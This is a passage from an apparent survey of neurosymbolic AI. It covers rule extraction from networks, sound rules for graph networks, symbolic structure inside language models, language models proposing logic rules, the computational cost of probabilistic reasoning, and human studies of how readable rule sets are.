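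So far the concept values were given. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) learned the rules and the concept extractor together, starting with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation, their program makes altered copies of the model. Some copies gain a random rule, and others gain a version of the newest rule with one condition missing. The program trains each copy's network by abduction and usually keeps one that does better than its parent. In 150 runs with 30 hidden sets of rules, median accuracy was close to 100%. The method needed much more computation than an ordinary network, and the list of concepts was still fixed in advance.

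### Imitating a trained network

Many organisations already have a network that works and want to know what it has learned. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 methods for turning what a trained model has learned into symbolic form. A common approach is to fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network. Engineers run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a decision tree or a rule list to predict those outputs instead of the true answers. They then measure fidelity:

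fidelity = inputs on which surrogate and network agree ÷ all inputs tested

Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a good surrogate also copies the network's mistakes.

Suppose a network that drives a car from camera images has learned to stop for red lights and for the white stripes of a crossing, but not for people. In 990 of 1,000 test images, people and crossings appear together or not at all, so the surrogate rule "if pedestrian or red light, stop" matches the network. In the other ten, someone crosses where there are no stripes, and the network outputs "go". The surrogate has 99% fidelity, but a passenger who had read it would expect the car to stop in those ten cases.

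More test images of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since the people in them would still mostly cross at crossings. Even a surrogate that agreed with the network on every possible input could reach its answers by different steps. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) reports a dispute over whether to explain models after the fact. Cynthia Rudin argues against it because the explanations can mislead, while Gilpin and colleagues would accept such explanations if users are clearly told about their limits.

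### Rules that hold for every input

A group at the University of Oxford has looked for rules that come with a guarantee. They study graph neural networks, which are often used to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. Such a network gives each point in the graph a list of numbers, then updates each list over several rounds using the lists of linked points. If a final number reaches a threshold, the network predicts the corresponding fact.

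A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible set of facts, the network predicts everything the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything the network predicts. Unlike soundness, fidelity covers only the inputs that someone tested.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined R-GCN, one of the most popular networks of this type. They looked for sound rules in Datalog, a language of simple if-then rules like those in the hospital program. To make sound rules easier to learn, they built some of the training data from known rules, such as "if R links x to y, then S links x to y". On one such dataset, R-GCN was right 99.66% of the time. Yet they proved that no Datalog rule was sound for that model, or for any other R-GCN they trained in the standard way.

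The proof relies on the fact that new information never removes a Datalog conclusion but can remove a prediction made by a network with negative weights. For example, a network might score "Ana must avoid amoxicillin" by adding 2 points for her penicillin allergy and subtracting 0.1 for each of her other prescriptions, with a threshold of 1. If she has no other prescriptions, the score is 2 and the network predicts the fact, but eleven prescriptions lower the score to 0.9 and remove the prediction, even though she is still allergic. Morris and colleagues showed that added facts could suppress every output of their trained R-GCNs in this way.

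This standard is strict because a single artificial set of facts is enough to disqualify a rule, even if no hospital would hold such data. Morris and colleagues propose looser definitions as future work. The result means that nobody can rely on any such rule to describe what the network will do, but it does not mean that the networks usually broke the rules on ordinary data.

They also tried setting all negative weights to zero during training, so that adding facts can never lower a score. Researchers can then easily check a rule by giving the network only the facts in the rule's conditions and seeing whether it predicts the conclusion. On the dataset with 99.66% accuracy, 98% of the planted rules became sound, with no loss of accuracy. But a network without negative weights cannot learn a rule with an exception, and it did much worse on another dataset that mixed plain rules with rules containing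 "not". Restricting only some of the network's outputs gave results in between.

| Outputs that new facts cannot lower | Accuracy | Planted plain rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.0% | 0% |
| more than a quarter | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than half | 69.6% | 30% |
| all | 66.9% | 52% |

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the soundness check to networks that rate possible facts with a separate scoring function.

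Many graph networks average over neighbouring points instead of adding them up. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves that some of these networks, even without negative weights, have no equivalent in first-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog. One example is a network that predicts a fact about a point when that fact holds for at least half of its neighbours.

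They could still construct a sound rule for any single prediction. On a benchmark about universities, those rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the program first searched for a simpler rule. Some of the simpler rules were sensible, such as "research assistants are graduate students", but others were absurd. One was that everything is a publication, even though the networks were right 91.5% of the time on average. Publications in that data have no incoming links, so the network had to accept a point with no links as a publication. Because negative weights were forbidden, nothing could then count against that label for any other point.

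The absurd rule is a faithful account of a badly trained network. A surrogate fitted to ordinary examples could easily have hidden the fault.

### Replacing a network's numbers with a formula

Researchers can look for symbols in a network's internal numbers instead of imitating the network from outside. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Thomas McCoy and three colleagues, is an extensive attempt to find them.

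A network stores a sentence as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If it only added a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. McCoy and colleagues test whether networks use something close to a tensor product representation, which co-author Paul Smolensky proposed decades ago. This representation pairs each word, called a filler, with its position, called a role, by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector.

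Take cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The subject is in the left column and the object in the right, so the order is no longer lost. Real networks would not keep the roles so neatly apart, so the full formula also allows the result to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

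E = W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b

Here f<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>i</sub> are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W does the stretching and rotating, and b does the shifting.

The researchers first guess which fillers and roles matter. A program then adjusts the formula so that its vectors match the network's as closely as possible. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the network finish the task. If the answers stay correct, the formula has preserved the information the network needs.

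The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. A replacement formula whose roles marked each letter's position from both ends gave the correct list at least 97% of the time on average for all twelve combinations of task and network type. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did badly.

They next studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and looked at the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. The network reconstructed simple sentences perfectly from the formula's vectors, and it often reconstructed complicated ones better from those than from the real vectors. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it was right 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the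 models have an approximate symbolic structure, and that the formula is a cleaner version of it.

That experiment didn't show whether the language models use the structure. To test this, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the varying parts of the input, in every layer, while it did six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

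The strongest evidence comes from editing. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. Without changing the text, the researchers subtracted the formula's term for a 3 in that position and added the term for an 8 in the same position. If the model uses this structure, it should now answer −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

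For almost every network, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic, the formula also predicted pairings that were not used to fit it, such as the letter C in third place, well above chance. This success makes it unlikely that the networks merely store a separate vector for each pairing.

McCoy and colleagues say that their formula describes the vectors but doesn't explain how the network produces them, how later layers use them, or how the structure arises in training. Researchers must also guess the roles, and a successful guess may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. All the tasks have a narrow, fixed form, and about one edit in ten fails.

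The formula falls even further short for someone who wants rules. It can show that GPT-OSS has stored a 3 in a certain position, which resembles a fact in a knowledge base, but it does not show the procedure that turns the stored numbers into −14.

### Language models as authors of rules

Language models can also write rules directly. In Benterki and colleagues' system ALBI, a language model takes over the job of proposing rules from Popper's search program. It works in a loop:

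1. The language model receives the background facts, the examples and the names it may use, and writes three candidate sets of rules.
2. Prolog, a long-established logic programming language, runs each candidate on all the examples.
3. The program ranks the candidates. Any set that yields no negative examples beats any set that yields some, and shorter sets win ties.
4. If the best candidate is incomplete but yields no negative examples, the program keeps its good rules and asks for more to cover the remaining examples. If it fails otherwise, the model receives a description of the failure with some of the examples it got wrong.

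Benterki and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 standard tasks. All three solved every task, as did Popper. The language models needed fewer than two rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but were at least four times slower overall.

The program automatically catches most failures and sorts them into three types: rules that yield negative examples, rules that miss positive ones, and rules that Prolog cannot read. A worse error is a wrong rule that fits all the examples, because a solver cannot filter it out. After finding a correct answer, ALBI prompts the model to simplify it, and on one task GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into a wrong one. The test did not expose the mistake because the task had no negative examples.

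The models might also have guessed rules from familiar names such as "parent", so Benterki and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as p1 and p2. The models still solved every task, but needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. Some rules also became longer, and the solution to one puzzle grew from two rules to seven. Meaningful names therefore help the model find more readable rules, as well as helping people read them.

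ALBI's language model can also miss a suitable rule, so finding nothing doesn't show that none exists. Popper searches all the rules its language allows, so if it finishes without an answer, none exists in that language.

*ReaComp* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model writes a search program once and that program then finds the rules by itself. Each program cost between $0.30 and $1.34 to create. Combinations of these programs solved 91.3% of an easier set of tasks and 84.7% of a harder one without further calls to a language model. One program used its own approximate checker, which could reject rules that the official checker would have accepted.

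### Comparing the three sources

| Source | Readability | Faithfulness | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | depends on the length penalty | exact from concepts to decision, because the rules make the decision | engineers choose the columns |
| Extraction from a network | surrogates can be short; sound rules can be long or absurd | measured on test inputs for a surrogate, proved for a sound rule | researchers must guess which concepts the network uses |
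| Proposals from a language model | often short, with help from familiar names | exact once the rules run without the language model | engineers supply the names, though the model may add general operations such as "not equal" |

Learned rules and rules proposed by a language model have the same advantage in faithfulness over extracted rules, because the rules themselves make the decisions. A reader can follow what a rule does without knowing why the language model proposed it. With extraction, the network still makes the decisions, so the reader has to trust that the rules match what the network does.

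Poor vocabulary affects all three. In the driving log, the missing column for cyclists made rain and darkness look like a reason to stop. A surrogate with the same columns would have to use rain and darkness to approximate a network that stops for cyclists. A language model could suggest "cyclist" as the missing concept, but Benterki and colleagues leave the invention of new concepts to future work. Someone would still have to label the cyclists in the images or train a network to find them.

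## Does built-in knowledge make a model smaller or cheaper?

The hypothesis of Marra and colleagues that built-in knowledge makes a model simpler is hard to test in general, because people measure a model's size and cost in at least five ways:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its neural network
- the number of training examples
- the energy that training and use consume
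- the number and length of its rules
- the work that a computer does for each prediction

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A hospital program with 100,000 hand-written rules has no parameters and needs no training examples, but it is still large, and none of the five measures includes the labour of writing the rules. A short list of rules takes little compute to run, but a program may have to search for a long time to find those rules.

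### Fewer answers to tell apart

Digit addition shows why a rule might shrink the learning problem. Two numbers with N digits each can add up to anything from 0 to 2 × (10<sup>N</sup> − 1), so a network that picks the sum directly has to choose among 2 × 10<sup>N</sup> − 1 answers. A model that already has the rule of addition only needs to recognise the ten digits, 0 to 9, however long the numbers are.

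| Digits in each number | Outputs, one for each sum | Outputs, sum given digit by digit | Outputs of a digit reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 199 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | 19,999 | 42 | 10 |
| 15 | about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 152 | 10 |

The third column comes from a remedy that *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) uses in its own system. A network can give the sum one digit at a time, which takes only 10N + 2 outputs. Most of the difference between the second and fourth columns therefore comes from a wasteful way of writing the answer.

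Without the rule, however, the network still has to learn how the digits combine. Van Krieken and colleagues also report results for Embed2Sym, an earlier system that can predict the digits of the sum using a network with no built-in knowledge of addition. That network was right 97% of the time for one-digit numbers and 84% for two-digit numbers, but less than 1% for four-digit numbers.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of DeepProbLog, lists the layer sizes of the system's digit reader and of the ordinary network it was compared with. Based on those sizes, the digit reader has about 44,000 parameters for both one-digit and two-digit sums. The ordinary network has up to 78,000 for one-digit sums and up to 164,000 for two-digit sums. The difference in accuracy between the two systems was greatest when there were few training examples.

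| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

For one-digit numbers, the rule let DeepProbLog do almost as well with 3,000 examples as the ordinary network did with 30,000.

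There is also a mathematical guarantee. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) considers tasks in which the rules and labels leave only one possible meaning for each concept. It proves that the number of examples needed then grows no faster than

(1/κ) × log(|B| / ε)

where |B| is the number of combinations of concept values that can occur, κ is a lower limit on the probability of each combination, and ε is the error that engineers will accept. Because probabilities add up to 1, κ can't be larger than 1/|B|. Two two-digit numbers have 10,000 combinations of digits, so 1/κ is at least 10,000, yet DeepProbLog reached 72.7% with only 150 examples. The guarantee thus shows that enough data will work, but doesn't explain why so little was enough. If the rules and labels leave several possible meanings, the same analysis shows that more data of the same kind can't separate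 them.

### When a larger network catches up

Few rules are as exact and informative as addition. To test other rules, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt wrote a program that generates random rules and data that obey them, which let them change one property of a task at a time (*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, 2026).

One experiment compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that predicted the final answer directly. The two did about equally well when the rule was very loose or very strict. DeepProbLog did better in between, and its advantage was greatest with small networks. The ordinary network caught up as the networks got deeper. This fits the hypothesis, because the rule made up for a lack of network capacity.

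In another experiment, a network had to predict several yes-or-no values, and a rule limited which combinations were valid. One method used a solver to change any invalid answer to the nearest valid one. Another method, which was not given the rule, added a second network that predicted the values one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. The table shows how much each method improved on the plain network's accuracy.

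| Training examples | Rule applied by a solver | Second network, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3% | +8.4% |
| 400 | +6.1% | +9.4% |
| 4,000 | +2.9% | +6.1% |
| 16,000 | +1.7% | +3.9% |

The second network did best throughout and learned most of the rule from the data. In a related test, it broke the rule in 1.1% of its answers, compared with 10.5% for the plain network. Only the solver can guarantee that every answer is valid, but anyone who cares only about accuracy might do better to spend the effort on a more capable network.

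Comparing different kinds of model doesn't show whether the rules or the design made the difference. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests the same kind of neurosymbolic model with and without rules. The model predicts whether a pupil will answer the next maths question correctly, and the rules describe signs that a pupil has or hasn't mastered a topic. Its score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. With the rules, the model scored over 0.80 after training on 10% of the data. It predicted better than the version without rules at every amount of training data tested, although all the data came from one group of sixth-grade pupils.

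### One condition, 352,716 rules

Knowledge that is simple to state can take a huge number of rules. Suppose a doctor should refer a patient if most of three symptoms are present. Written as if-then rules, this takes three, one for each pair of symptoms. With 21 symptoms, "most" means at least 11, and the list grows to 352,716 rules, one for each set of 11.

No shorter list of this kind would work. For each patient with exactly 11 of the symptoms, the list needs a rule that names all 11. If the rule left one out, it would also apply to a patient with only the other ten, who should not get a referral. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 symptoms from 21, and each needs its own rule, so the full list would mention almost 3.9 million conditions.

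A single unit in a neural network can express the same thing by counting:

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>21</sub> ≥ 11

Each x is 1 if the symptom is present and 0 if it is not. The unit needs only 21 weights, all equal to 1, and a threshold of 11. It is also much easier for a person to read than the list.

Rules can be shorter if they build on one another. For example, at least five of the first eight symptoms are present if at least five of the first seven are, or if at least four of the first seven are present and the eighth is too. Fewer than 500 short rules like these are enough to express "at least 11 of 21". The number of rules in a model therefore depends heavily on the language they are written in.

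### The cost of uncertain concepts

A short rule can still take a lot of computation to apply. If the concept values are certain, a program applies the rule once. But a concept extractor gives probabilities, and computing the exact probability of a decision may require considering every combination of values. The table for the stop rule had only four rows, but 30 yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations.

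Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula, as in the total of 0.92 for the stop rule, is known as weighted model counting. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give this example:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, a or b must hold, and if b holds, c must hold too. Four of the eight combinations of a, b and c satisfy the formula. The probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.25 for c.

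| a | b | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The weighted model count is their total, 0.475.

The general problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that involve counting solutions. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula, and most computer scientists expect none exists. Even approximating the answer with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding out whether a formula has any solution. Maene and colleagues prove that the gradients needed for training are as hard to calculate as the probabilities.

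### Compiling rules into circuits

A program can often avoid going through every row. In the example, if b is true, the formula holds exactly when c does. If b is false, it holds exactly when a does. The total is therefore

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475

These two multiplications and one addition form a small circuit like those DeepProbLog builds. A program compiles the formula once and can then reuse the circuit with new probabilities for each image. The time per image is proportional to the circuit's size.

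In DeepProbLog's one-digit addition task, preparing the rules and compiling them into a circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example, while running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. In a simplified poker game, the same steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Reusing circuits therefore avoids most of the computing time. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each sum, no matter how many images are used. *NeurASP* (2023), which presents a similar system, reports that DeepProbLog trained much more slowly when it built a new circuit for every pair of images at every step.

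*KLay* (2024) rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once, which was more than ten times faster than the alternatives on large circuits. But a program still has to build the circuit first, and Marra and colleagues note that the circuit's size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that compiles rules about numerical outputs. Compilation timed out on all but their loosest rules. A solver that corrected one answer at a time handled every rule they tried.

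Sometimes reorganising the calculation removes the problem. For the sum of two 15-digit numbers, van Krieken and colleagues estimate that exact inference would have to go through around 10<sup>15</sup> options. But a program can handle the probabilities the way a person adds on paper, working one column at a time and never carrying more than 1. For each column and each possible carry, only ten pairs of digits give the right digit in the sum, so 15 columns need about 300 pairs. The result is still exact, but the programmer has to notice the shortcut, and many rules don't have one.

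### What approximation gives up

When exact calculation takes too long, a program can leave out some of the possibilities. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fills in one concept at a time and stops filling them in once the rest can't change the decision. In the driving example, a red light is enough to decide "stop", so the program can count its probability of 0.9 towards "stop" without looking at the pedestrian. If it has to finish there, it can guarantee that the probability of "stop" is between 0.9 and 1. If it has time to check the pedestrian, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 to get exactly 0.92. Scallop's shortcut of keeping only the most probable proofs sets no such limits on the error.

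Another approach, used in van Krieken and colleagues' system A-NeSI, trains a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning. Valentin and colleagues compared the methods on addition, giving each the same short training. The table shows accuracy and the seconds of reasoning per training example.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0%, 0.478 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
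| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.030 s | 87.4%, 0.478 s | 83.2%, 6.134 s | timed out |
| DPNL, with a time limit | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.027 s | 82.7%, 0.265 s | 72.3%, 1.945 s |
| Scallop, most probable proofs | 82.6%, 0.024 s | 75.2%, 0.952 s | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, with explanations | 89.5%, 0.021 s | 77.1%, 0.022 s | 65.8%, 0.027 s | 70.2%, 0.035 s |

On numbers of up to four digits, the time limit lowered DPNL's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. On eight-digit numbers, where every method had more training, DPNL's results varied widely from run to run. A-NeSI was much faster on long numbers but less accurate. The short training explains part of the accuracy gap, since van Krieken and colleagues reached about 92% accuracy with A-NeSI on four-digit numbers.

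Approximation can become much less accurate when the time limit is cut slightly. In one task, a model had to decide whether a 4-by-4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. With a limit of 0.06 seconds per grid, DPNL was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 0.08 seconds, it was right 88% of the time, and longer limits helped little.

Random sampling has a similar problem at the start of training, because an untrained network spreads its probability over so many combinations that a random sample almost never fits the label. Maene and colleagues trained a model on four-digit addition with exact inference and found that sampling would have given a useful estimate of the gradient only after about 700 steps. They also found that existing approximations without guarantees performed poorly on problems that exact methods could solve easily.

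Approximation in training doesn't have to make the finished model harder to inspect. After training, A-NeSI can drop its second network, take the most probable digits and add them with the ordinary rule. With this method, it added 15-digit numbers correctly about 76% of the time, close to the 74% expected from a network that recognises 99% of single digits. When the second network predicted the sum instead, accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%. The written rule is also easier to read than the second network, and applying it takes little computation once the digits have been predicted.

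### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

The largest reported energy saving comes from robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic system with π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The simulated arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving a stack of blocks from one area to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

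In the neurosymbolic system, a symbolic planner finds a sequence of moves, and small neural networks then carry out each move. The researchers adapted two versions of π0 to the task. One received only the instruction to play the game, and the other received a correct plan, one step at a time.

| | π0, one instruction | π0 with a correct plan | Planner with learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 300 | 300 | 50 |
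| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Success on single moves | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

No system had seen the four-block puzzle in training. The neurosymbolic system used about one-eightieth of the training energy of the better π0 version. Including failed attempts, it also used about 0.9 kilojoules per three-block puzzle solved, compared with 23 for π0. The π0 training figures cover only the adaptation to this task, not the much larger original training, but π0 is meant to be adaptable to many tasks, so its users can spread the energy used in the original training across them.

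The planner learned the rules of the puzzle from demonstrations, without anyone writing them in, using the method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A person labels each demonstrated skill and compares pictures to mark which demonstrations begin or end in the same situation. A program joins the situations into a graph, with an arrow for each move. A solver then looks for the simplest set of conditions and actions that would produce exactly that graph. When the robot is in use, a person also specifies the starting position and the goal.

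This is less work than writing rules, but it still supplies a lot of structure. The method assumes the graph is complete and correct, so a missing arrow means a move is impossible or forbidden. The graph therefore encodes the ban on putting a larger block on a smaller one, even though nobody stated it. π0 received no graph and had to work out the rules from demonstrations.

The puzzle also suits planners, since it has few positions, exact rules and a clear goal. But planning explains little of the gap on the three-block puzzle, because π0 failed even with a correct plan. The shortest solution takes seven moves. If each move succeeded or failed independently at the rate in the table, π0 with one instruction would solve the puzzle 38% of the time (0.87<sup>7</sup>) and the neurosymbolic system 93% (0.99<sup>7</sup>). The actual results were 34% and 95%, so most of the difference could come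 from how reliably each system picks up and places a block.

Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements. They used a default setting in π0's training software meant for a different type of data, but turning it off did not change the overall pattern. They also asked GPT-5, a general model from 2025, to write plans from pictures, and 84% of its plans were optimal. A good plan may therefore not require a planner trained on hand-labelled data.

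The symbols helped with movement as well as planning. The learned rules determine which objects matter for each move, and the small network for that move receives only those objects' positions relative to the robot's gripper. A separate network trained to locate the blocks also helped.

Lorang and colleagues also tested small networks without the planner, which never solved the puzzle, even with 500 demonstrations of the whole task. The planner was therefore essential to a system of this size, but the comparison with π0 can't separate the energy saved by the planner from the energy saved by using small networks built for a single task.

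## Can people follow the rules, and how many?

The number of rules matters to readers as well as to computers. Anyone can check the four rows of the stop rule, but a program that diagnoses infections or assembles computer orders may need hundreds or thousands of rules. Researchers have tested how well people use sets of up to about a dozen rules. For larger sets, the main evidence is the history of expert systems and, since November 2026, a 17-million-line mathematical proof.

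### Reading a dozen rules

The same knowledge can be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems with decision tables, decision trees and written rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most preferred them.

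Written rules differ among themselves too. Suppose engineers add the exception for emergency vehicles to the stop rule and write the result as a decision list:

1. If there is a pedestrian, stop.
2. Otherwise, if the car is an emergency vehicle, go.
3. Otherwise, if there is a red light, stop.
4. Otherwise, go.

Rule 3 applies only if there is no pedestrian and the car is not an emergency vehicle, but it doesn't state those conditions. In a longer list, a reader has to remember many such unstated conditions. A decision set avoids this by stating all of a rule's conditions in the rule itself. Here it would need only "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and "if there is a red light and the car is not an emergency vehicle, stop", with "go" as the default.

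*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared how well 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford understood decision sets and decision lists. Each student saw either a decision set with 12 rules or a decision list with 11, both learned from the same medical records. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a disease. In two more questions, they described in plain language all the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease.

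| Result | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Although these students already knew how if-then-else rules work, a common mistake with the list was forgetting that a rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Most could still answer a question about particular symptoms, but they could not say what the list as a whole implied about a disease.

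When no rule in the decision set applies to a patient, the model uses a default, and when two rules for different diseases apply, it uses a tie-breaker. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that one or the other happened in 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the data. The tie-breaker picks the rule that did better on the training data, which a reader can't see from the rules.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed answers from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over any answer. The rules described the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out the model's recommendation,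 check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would affect the result.

The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Defining intermediate concepts separately by name, instead of spelling them out in the rules | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
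| One more repetition of a relevant condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

After a strict correction for the number of tests, intermediate concepts had a clear effect for both medicine and food, length for only one of them, and repetition for neither. More complex rules did not clearly make people less accurate, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. This matters because someone who wants to challenge a decision often asks that kind of question, such as whether the car would still have stopped if the light had been green.

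The result on intermediate concepts is a concern for neurosymbolic models, which put named concepts between the input and the decision. But the aliens' concepts were unfamiliar, so readers had to look up each definition, which they wouldn't need to do for a concept like "pedestrian". Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether named concepts help more when people already know them or meet them often. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that people's understanding of a logic program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained concepts without meaningful names. A good name can therefore save readers effort, as long as the concept has the meaning its name suggests.

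### Noticing when the model is wrong

A person who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate apartment prices. The model was a weighted sum rather than a set of rules, adding a fixed amount for each bathroom, another for each square foot, and so on.

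In the first three experiments, the model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and participants saw either all its weights or only its predicted price. The predicted prices were the same in every version for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw none. But seeing a simple formula did not make people follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better to accept its price than to adjust it.

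The researchers then included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it predicted a price that was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, but a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

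Something similar could happen with rules. A passenger checking how the stop rule gets from "no pedestrian" and "no red light" to "go" may be too busy to notice a cyclist. The experiments don't show this directly, since they tested only one weighted sum, on people without special knowledge of property.

The apartment experiments also provide one strong argument for readable models. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. With a black box, they would have had to search for such cases. Readability helped the researchers find faults in advance, even though it hindered people who used the model one apartment at a time.

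### Learning from a machine's rules

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a more demanding test of whether people understand what a program has learned. A weak learner only improves its own predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner goes further and teaches people, so that they perform better than they would after studying examples alone. Researchers can measure this with a subtraction:

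effect of the explanation = average score with examples and explanation − average score with examples only

A positive result means that the explanation helped, and a negative one means that it did harm.

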